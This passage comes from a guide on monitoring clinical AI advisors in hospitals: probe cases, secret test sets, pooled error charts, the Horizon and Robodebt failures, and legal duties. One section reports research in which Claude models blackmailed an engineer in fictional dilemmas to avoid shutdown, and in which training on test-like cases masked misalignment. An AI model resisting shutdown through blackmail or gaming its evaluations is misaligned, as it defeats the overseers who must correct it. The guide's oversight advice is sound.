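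Invented probe cases may also understate how often an advisor makes harmful choices. A hospital that used only the invented cases would have seen a harmful choice in about one case in ten, while the rate in the real cases was nearly one in two. Omar and colleagues suggest that an unsafe request looks more legitimate in real clinical text. The two sets also contained different requests, which may explain part of the gap.

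The study can't show whether the reminder made the models too cautious, because every case contained an unsafe request and the researchers counted verification, refusal and referral to a senior as safe. A model that referred every question to a senior doctor would have had a perfect score. A hospital that adds such a reminder to its advisor should therefore include probe cases with proper requests and count how often the advisor raises needless doubts about them.

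The models' answers also varied from run to run. Nordqvist reports that in 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs, the model gave the same type of answer every time. In the rest, the answers sometimes switched between safe and harmful. The hospital should therefore run each version of a probe case several times. The study did not test clinicians on the same cases or estimate the risk to real patients, whom a nurse or pharmacist may protect by questioning the order.

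### Keep a fixed set of probe cases secret

To detect a new bias, the hospital needs to test the advisor on the same cases, with the same wording, after every update the hospital logs and about once a month to catch unannounced changes. If the cases or wording change, the hospital will not know whether a different result comes from the advisor or the test.

A change in the results does not show what caused it. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* tracked the traits that models associated with the candidates during the campaign. Fortune (2025) reports that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models linked Biden less strongly with almost every trait except "incompetent". They linked Harris more strongly with "charismatic" and "compassionate", and Donald Trump more strongly with "competent" and "trustworthy".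 The researchers cautioned that the news did not necessarily cause these shifts. In a hospital, a new model, an edited prompt or a newly retrieved guideline could each change the answers to the same 200 pairs.

The hospital should keep most of the cases secret, even from the company that supplies the advisor. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on cases like those in a test can improve its results on that test. The test put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. After the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well.

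However, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such cases, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the models that followed it. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

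A good test score sometimes does reflect good performance beyond the test. The same team trained a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, a task quite different from the test. That model did as well as the others on the test and better on a broader assessment. The value of a score therefore depends partly on how the developer achieved it, which a hospital seldom knows.

If the example hospital gave its advisor's provider all 200 pairs, the provider could train the model to answer them consistently, and the model might still agree with doctors in every other case. The hospital can instead describe the fault and share a few examples. It could also write 100 extra pairs and hold them back. If the advisor later does well on the regular pairs but badly on the unused ones, the test has probably leaked. A leak could happen whenever the hospital runs its probe cases, because they go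 to the provider's computers, so the contract should forbid the provider to train on them.

### Test the product that staff use

A test of the underlying model may not predict how the finished product behaves. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* notes that most safety tests of clinical language models cover one model used in one way. In the Mount Sinai study, a short reminder in the prompt cut harmful choices by 6.5 percentage points, and a supplier may add or remove such a reminder without telling the hospital.

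Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in one of their fictional dilemmas a name other than Claude. They think the model was then acting out a character from a story instead of the one its safety training had taught it. These scenarios were extreme, and an advisor on antibiotic doses may not have this problem. But suppliers often sell a model under their own brand name, so the hospital should run its probe cases with the name and instructions that its staff will use.

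A dispute over a test of voting information shows how much the choice of interface can matter. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, repeatedly asked seven AI platforms about 63 close races in the November 2026 elections. It copied its questions word for word from Google's suggestions of popular searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

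NPR, the American public radio network, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had questioned the result for Claude. Part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that its results on the ordinary website were comparable. A hospital can avoid such a dispute by entering its probe cases through the screens its clinicians use, or at least by checking that a sample gives the same results there as through the developer interface.

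Most of these results concern accuracy, but the test also included natural pairs, because the researchers asked four of the questions in both Spanish and English in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. For questions about voting, the platforms refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% in English. Scoring only the answers people received would have missed this difference. A hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients could test its advisor in the same way.

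The test was less suited to finding political bias. It included hostile questions based on attacks against Democratic candidates in ten races, and these changed which sources the platforms cited. Reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31%. But the test had no matching questions based on attacks against Republicans, so it could not show whether the platforms favoured one party.

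### Compare models from different companies

The hospital can also give its probe cases to models from other companies. If its own advisor changes 50 of 200 answers when the doctor states a plan and two other models change about five each, the problem is probably specific to that advisor. If all three change about 50, the panel should review the cases again, because the models may share a bias or the doctor's plan may be better evidence than the panel assumed.

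Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that the advice is sound. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) gives an example from the same election project. In October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented most of its survey results. By then, the polls had appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 races, and major poll aggregators, including the one at *The New York Times*, had used them too. Someone who checked an AI's answer against another platform or an aggregator could have found the same false number in both. FiftyPlusOne, one of the aggregators, exposed the fraud after examining the firm's raw data. A hospital could do the equivalent by reading the original trials behind a guideline that every model follows.

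### Add up the recommendations

Simple totals can reveal some biases even when every recommendation is acceptable. Suppose that either of two drugs would suit 3,000 of the example hospital's patients each year, and the advisor has always recommended the more expensive one to half of them. An update raises that share to 54%. After six months and 1,500 recommendations, the increase is about three times its standard error, so the hospital can detect it without reviewing individual cases.

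The hospital can also count errors by direction. If errors are usually split evenly between too high and too low, about 100 of 200 wrong doses should be too low. If reviewers find 130 that are too low, the excess of 30 is more than four standard deviations, so the advisor is probably biased towards low doses, even though the total number of errors hasn't changed.

Totals are harder to interpret when they compare groups of patients. Patients with one insurer may receive fewer scans because they are younger, or because the insurer refuses to pay. The hospital should compare patients with the same condition and similar age, but some differences will remain. Totals by drug can also mislead, because a shortage or a price cut may change what the advisor should recommend. Paired cases can settle many of these questions. If patients with insurer B receive fewer scans, the hospital can write 200 pairs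 of cases that differ only in the insurer. If the advice is the same within every pair, the insurer's name is probably not the cause.

The two methods also fail in different ways. A total covers every real patient but may hide a bias that affects only a few of them. In the example hospital, the pairs would immediately reveal that the advisor agrees too readily in 2% of decisions, but the total number of scans or admissions might hardly change, especially if some doctors plan to do too much and others too little.

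### What probe cases miss

A model may behave differently when a case looks like a test. Invented patients often have tidy histories and one obvious problem, unlike real patients. The hospital can make its cases more realistic by taking past records, removing identifying details, and changing one fact. It should also compare the results with the advisor's log. If the advisor shows no sycophancy in the probe cases but endorses doctors' plans far more often than the audit's reviewers do, the probe cases are probably giving false reassurance. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make advanced AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

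People can't write pairs to test for a bias they haven't thought of. Suppose the example hospital's advisor gives worse advice when a doctor dictates her notes instead of typing them. If every probe case has typed notes, the advisor will answer all 200 pairs consistently however often the hospital runs them. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update but had no test for it in their release process, so less obvious biases are even more likely to go untested.

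The hospital can get ideas for new pairs from unexplained totals, disagreements between models, and staff who feel that something is off, as OpenAI's expert testers did. It can also use software to vary details at random, such as the day of the week, the order of the drugs or the length of the notes. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites work in which generating a wider range of tests revealed more unsafe behaviour than a fixed set did.

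Such a search produces many false alarms, as tests for drift do, so the hospital should test any suspicious detail again on new pairs. The search covers only details that the software can change. Because it tests each detail on only a few pairs, it will find a strong bias more easily than a weak one.

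## Act on a warning sign

Institutions often have evidence of a silent failure long before they act on it. Clinicians at Brigham knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders had not heard of. More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version of Epic's sepsis model four years after an audit showed that it missed two-thirds of cases.

Two scandals outside medicine, over the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system and Australia's Robodebt scheme, show how long an institution can ignore such evidence. In both, officials trusted a computer's output over the people who said it was wrong. Neither system was a modern AI advisor, and Robodebt relied only on matching records and dividing annual income by 26.

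### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, a system run by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The Post Office read its contracts with subpostmasters, who ran local branches, as making them liable for almost any shortfall in the accounts.

Subpostmasters noticed the errors first, because Horizon reported missing money that they knew they had not taken. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, began reporting problems in 2000. He refused to pay for shortfalls he could not investigate, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Jo Hamilton, in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000. The figure doubled when she followed the instructions she was given.

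The Post Office attributed such shortfalls to theft or carelessness. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble, so each thought they were at fault. Many covered the shortfalls from their savings, and some pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. Every repayment and guilty plea looked like proof that Horizon was right. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's records.

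In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug in the Horizon accounting software that had affected about 60 branches' accounts. They noted that news of the bug could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases. That autumn, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster, of stealing about £74,000, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but the people already convicted did not learn of this advice until 2020.

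Pressure from outside eventually exposed the faults. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and Bates and others formed a campaign group that year. A lawsuit by 555 people later forced the disclosure of Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019, a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. After a television drama caused a public outcry, Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024, which was 24 years after Bates's first reports.

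### Robodebt

Australia pays benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the government looked for overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, sometimes from years earlier, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that average every fortnight.

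For example, a woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. The average is

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight,

so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had earned nothing. The calculation was accurate only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim benefits because their income is not steady.

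A government lawyer advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers left out this warning. After the government automated the scheme in 2016, it sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients began to collect examples of false debts on a website, and Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department about the errors she saw.

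Officials replied that the letters only asked people to clarify their income, and that anyone who disagreed could send in payslips. This left the public to correct the errors. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind. An appeal might have led to a public ruling, but the department did not appeal, so it could lose individual cases and continue the scheme.

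The government conceded only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato, a recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from a legal aid service. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. In 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported that officials had also misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme.

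### What hospitals have that other institutions may lack

Hospitals have ignored warnings too, but they have several advantages in discovering errors.

| | In a hospital | In a benefits office or court |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually | A person who repays a false debt looks like one who owed it |
| Independent reviewers | Doctors from elsewhere can judge the same chart | The office that made the decision may also hold the only records |
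| A habit of reporting | Staff have forms for harm and near misses | A complaint may count only as a dispute about one case |
| People who are believed | Doctors usually take a patient's pain seriously | Officials may suspect that the person is lying to avoid payment |

A benefits office could draw a random sample of debts each month, including debts people have already paid, and have someone outside the office check them against payslips. It could also count how often a tribunal overturns its decisions and treat a run of similar rulings as a warning about the system. In Robodebt, that count would have given such a warning in 2017.

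Patients may be less able to warn about AI than about other dangers. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, notes that patients and families are often the first to detect harm. But they seldom see the AI tools hospitals use, so they can't connect the harm with the software.

### Agree on the action in advance

Officials could explain Horizon's errors away partly because nobody had decided beforehand what evidence would count against it. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a framework that Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital group, uses to prevent this. It monitors three things:

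- System integrity: whether the software runs, and whether changes to other systems have disrupted it.
- Performance: whether its output is still accurate as patients and medical practice change.
- Impact: whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

For each advisor, a plan names the measures, the dates when someone will review them, the person who must act if they change, and what that person will do. A plan for the example hospital might look like this:

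| | Measure | Review | Who acts | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | More than 32 refusals in a week (normally 19) | Weekly | The engineer on duty | Check the change log within a day and restore the previous version if possible |
| Performance | A CUSUM of wrong advice in labelled cases | Monthly | The data scientist | Label 200 more cases in two weeks, and find out which patients are affected |
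| Impact | A CUSUM of wrong final decisions | Monthly | The clinical lead | Limit the advice and begin a search for past cases |

Stanford has applied the framework to traditional models and to language models. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the company OwnYourAI, describes a traditional model that estimates which patients have peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. A review of the model's impact found that some measures of what happened after a prediction were below the required level. Stanford changed how staff used the predictions, and more of these patients then had the right examinations. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would have missed this problem, because the fault was in the work that followed the prediction.

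The second example is a language model that reads records to find patients who might benefit from hospice care, which aims at comfort near the end of life. A review soon after launch led Stanford to extend the model's use. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of clinicians' feedback on the model's suggestions was positive, but only 20% of the patients clinicians confirmed as suitable were referred to inpatient hospice care. Patients may decline a referral and Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit, so the low figure does not mean the advice was wrong. The gap between the two figures is still a reason for hospitals to measure impact as well as performance.

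A warning can also come from the clinicians who use the tool. *Trust but verify* (Keyes, 2025), a talk about Stanford's language models, describes a rise in how often clinicians disagree with a model as a sign that its prompt may need adjusting or that staff have changed how they write notes. The data science team then has to fix the problem. One monthly report showed that an older model made far more unsupported claims about patients than two others, and the team recommended retiring it. A fall in disagreement, like a fall in overrides, should also lead to a review.

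Deciding how large a change should trigger action is harder. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists this as an open research question. OwnYourAI mentions an acceptance band of 75% to 125% for decisions about retraining or retiring a model. If the example hospital applied such a band to its error rate, it would not act on its silent failure, because 4.5% is 112.5% of the normal 4.0%.

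### Cost and conflicting priorities

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring takes effort and money that many hospitals lack. They also say it is hard to introduce in complex organisations, where people have conflicting priorities and define success differently.

Another Stanford tool shows how this can happen. It reads records to find patients who could move to a unit for less serious cases, which frees beds for sicker patients. Shah and colleagues estimate that it adds at least $2.4 million a year in revenue, from 1,700 transfers. But they have no performance figure, because Stanford introduced the tool before the hospital consistently collected clinicians' feedback. A finance director could reasonably call the tool a success even though a safety officer could not tell how often it chose the wrong patient.

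Feedback from clinicians who use a tool is cheap but can be sparse. Keyes said of the cost of hiring clinicians to label cases, "whatever number you're thinking of, it's too low." He sees an advantage in hospitals because the users are clinicians, who can judge the output as part of their work. Yet only about 5% of users of Stanford's chat tool give feedback, and two-thirds of it is positive. The team used an automated method to check 719 of the tool's summaries and found an average of 2.33 claims per summary that the patient's record did not support.

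*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift. An informatics chief interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that about five years earlier, "we weren't monitoring anything." The chief's hospital then settled on annual checks.

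*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but no study reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Some projects may have had one that the studies didn't mention, but other hospitals can't learn from these studies how to organise such oversight.

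### Confirm the fault and limit the harm

When a warning arrives, the hospital can follow these steps:

1. Confirm that the fault is real. A named person checks the logs, the labels and a sample of cases by a fixed deadline.
2. Limit the advice, restore an earlier version or switch the advisor off.
3. Find the past cases that the fault may have affected.
4. Tell the people affected, starting with those who still need a test or treatment.
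5. Notify the provider, other institutions that use the advisor and, where the law requires it, the regulator.
6. Record the cause, add a probe case that would have revealed the fault, and check that the error rate has returned to its old baseline.

The deadline in the first step matters because an investigation can take months. The alarm may be false, or several changes may have happened at once, as in the San Francisco study of nausea after surgery. But the hospital can limit the advice before it knows the cause. In the example hospital, each week of delay adds about ten wrong decisions, one of which harms a patient.

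Switching the advisor off is not always the safest response. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the hospital's clinicians would be wrong in 6.0% of decisions without it, and that the error rate has risen from 4% to 9% for one tenth of patients but has not changed for the rest.

| Response | Wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|
| Leave the faulty advisor on | 4,500 |
| Switch it off for everyone | 6,000 |
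| Switch it off only for the affected tenth | 4,200 |
| Restore the earlier version for everyone | 4,000 |

Switching the advisor off for everyone would cause four times as many extra errors as the fault itself. Restoring the earlier version is best, but if the advisor uses a language model, the provider may have withdrawn that version. The next best choice is to hide the advice for the affected patients, if clinicians still have the skill to treat them without it. If the hospital does not know which patients are affected, it can warn all users and ask for a second opinion on high-risk decisions while it investigates.

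All errors count equally in these figures. If a possible fault, such as recommending a tenfold overdose, could kill someone, the hospital should hide that kind of advice at once and confirm the fault afterwards.

### Find and tell the patients affected

After the repair, the hospital still has to help the patients who received bad advice. Suppose it labels 20% of its decisions and detects the failure after seven months. Clinicians have made about 56,000 decisions in that time, and two reviewers would need nearly 19,000 hours to re-judge them all. The logs can narrow the search:

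| Cases that remain | Number |
|---|---|
| All decisions since the fault began | 56,000 |
| Patients in the affected tenth | 5,600 |
| The repaired advisor gives different advice | about 1,600 |
| The clinician followed the faulty advice | about 320 |
| The decision harmed the patient | about 32 |

Reviewing the last 320 or so decisions twice would take just over 100 hours. For the third row, the hospital must run the repaired advisor on the old records, which it can do only if it saved them as they stood at the time. If the advisor is a language model, the hospital should run each case several times. The hospital should also have reviewers check a random sample of the cases it excluded, in case the fault was wider than it thought.

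The search for affected patients has to go back to when the fault began, which may be long before the alarm. If the advice was missing, there is no bad recommendation to find, so the hospital has to list the patients who should have received advice. This can still prevent harm, because a patient on amiodarone whose doctor never saw the reminder to order a thyroid test can have the test now.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes that hospitals decide in advance who will investigate an AI incident, how they will inform patients, and how patients can seek redress. Hospitals should tell patients what went wrong, whether they need follow-up care, and that software contributed to the decision. Patients should not have to prove that the advisor harmed them, since the hospital has the logs. Australia's Robodebt scheme put the burden of proof on people who often no longer had their payslips.

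The hospital may hesitate to contact people who received wrong advice but came to no harm, because the news could worry them for no benefit. It can reasonably contact those who were harmed or need a test first, and publish a general notice for the rest. Someone other than the hospital's lawyers should decide this, since fear of legal claims helped keep Horizon's faults secret.

### Who may switch it off

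A hospital may have nobody both able and willing to switch off an AI advisor. The engineer who can stop it may not know how that would affect patients, and the doctor who sees the danger may not have access to the controls. According to IHI, some organisations share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. DiMe, a society for digital medicine, recommends a named steward for each model, a safety board, and a playbook that escalates from pausing the model to recalibrating it to retiring it. When three people share responsibility, each can wait for another to act, so it is probably safer to make one steward responsible and have the other two advise.

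A sensible rule makes the advice easy to pause and harder to restart. The steward or, at night, the senior clinician on duty could hide one kind of advice for up to three days without permission. The safety board would then have to decide whether to extend the pause. Nobody should be penalized for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, or staff will wait until they are certain something is wrong.

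The person who decides whether to keep using the advisor should not gain from keeping it. The Post Office investigated shortfalls, prosecuted the subpostmasters and collected the money, so it had reasons to trust Horizon at every stage. A hospital would have a milder form of the same conflict if the manager responsible for revenue also controlled the transfer tool.

An institution can also come to depend on an advisor so much that pausing it is dangerous. Stanford's transfer tool replaces the manual review of about 120 charts a day, or roughly four hours of work. Its hospice screen saves an estimated 6,570 hours a year, the work of three full-time staff. If a hospital no longer employs people to do this work, it can't simply return to the old method when the software fails. It should keep a written fallback plan, know which tasks it would drop first, and practise the plan on a quiet day.

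*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) called for a plan to remove a failing system safely. It also suggested "sunset" clauses for systems that change over time and whose performance nobody can monitor. Their licence would expire after a short period unless they passed a new evaluation. Removal then becomes the default, and anyone who wants to keep the advisor has to show that it still works. The hospital should begin the evaluation months before the expiry date, or it may have to choose between an untested advisor and none.

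### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act will require monitoring of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout the system's life. Under Article 26, an institution that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep the system logs it controls for at least six months. If the institution has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

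These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits or helping judges apply the law, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including many medical devices.

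*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that contracts state which monitoring the provider will do and which the hospital will do. For example, the provider could track software errors while the hospital tracks overrides and late diagnoses. Six months of logs would not go back far enough for many searches. The amiodarone fault at Brigham lasted more than three years.

In the United States, the duty to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA applies to medical devices. A hospital may therefore have no federal duty to report harm from decision-support software that meets the conditions described earlier for avoiding regulation as a device. In its revised guidance of January 2026, the FDA also said that it does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, when only one option is clinically appropriate.

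The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals monitor the quality of their AI tools after launch and report safety events confidentially to an independent body. The guidance is voluntary and is not an accreditation requirement.

Professional bodies are also trying to settle who is responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association has set out separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The association argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when they do not control how it is built or introduced. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists has drafted guidance asking each department to name one person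 who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director.

### Pool data across institutions

Each subpostmaster saw only their own puzzling accounts, so they didn't see the pattern until they found each other. Institutions that use the same AI advisor are in a similar position, but they could compare results from the start.

Suppose that an update causes the same failure in several hospitals like the example hospital, and that each labels 2% of its decisions. If they combine the results on one CUSUM with a threshold of 4.5, the average delays are:

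| Hospitals that share data | Time to detection | Extra wrong decisions in each hospital by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 years | 2,800 |
| 10 | 7 months | 280 |
| 50 | 41 days | 56 |

The chart needs about 11,200 labelled decisions however many hospitals contribute, but 50 hospitals collect them 50 times as fast as one. None of them has to label more cases than before. The shared chart would give a false alarm about once every 2.8 years.

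Pooling works this well only if all the hospitals have the fault. If it affects one hospital in 50, for example because that hospital changed its own prompt, the combined error rate rises from 4.0% to 4.01%, and the shared chart will probably never show it. Each hospital should therefore keep its own chart too. Comparing these charts can also help find the cause. If all the hospitals get worse in the same week, the likely cause is the provider's software, while a change in only one suggests a local cause.

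Inconsistent definitions are a major obstacle to combining data from different hospitals. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* examines a programme that Congress created in 2005 so that American hospitals could share safety data through specialised organisations. The report found that definitions of harm vary so widely that it is hard to combine events or follow national trends. Similarly, two hospitals could report different accuracy for the same AI sepsis model only because they define sepsis differently. Comparing each hospital with its own baseline avoids part of this problem, as long as the hospital doesn't change its definition.

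HHS OIG also found that uncertainty about confidentiality and other legal protections makes some hospitals reluctant to share data. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which oversees the programme, accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations. By March 2026 it had clarified the cybersecurity protections for data sent to the national database and the limits on its use. Two recommendations remain open: to align the programme better with other safety work, and to use new technologies and data sources.

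A July 2026 commentary from the National Academy of Medicine suggests a standard national measurement system, which could detect patterns across American health systems. That would take years to build, but a few hospitals that use the same advisor could agree on one definition of a wrong decision and share monthly counts of labelled cases and errors, without sending any patient records. ECRI's network can collect descriptions of strange cases, which these counts leave out.

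The provider should join as well, because it knows when it changed the software and which hospitals received the change. But it has a commercial interest in finding no fault, so the hospitals should keep the counts themselves and let someone independent run the chart.
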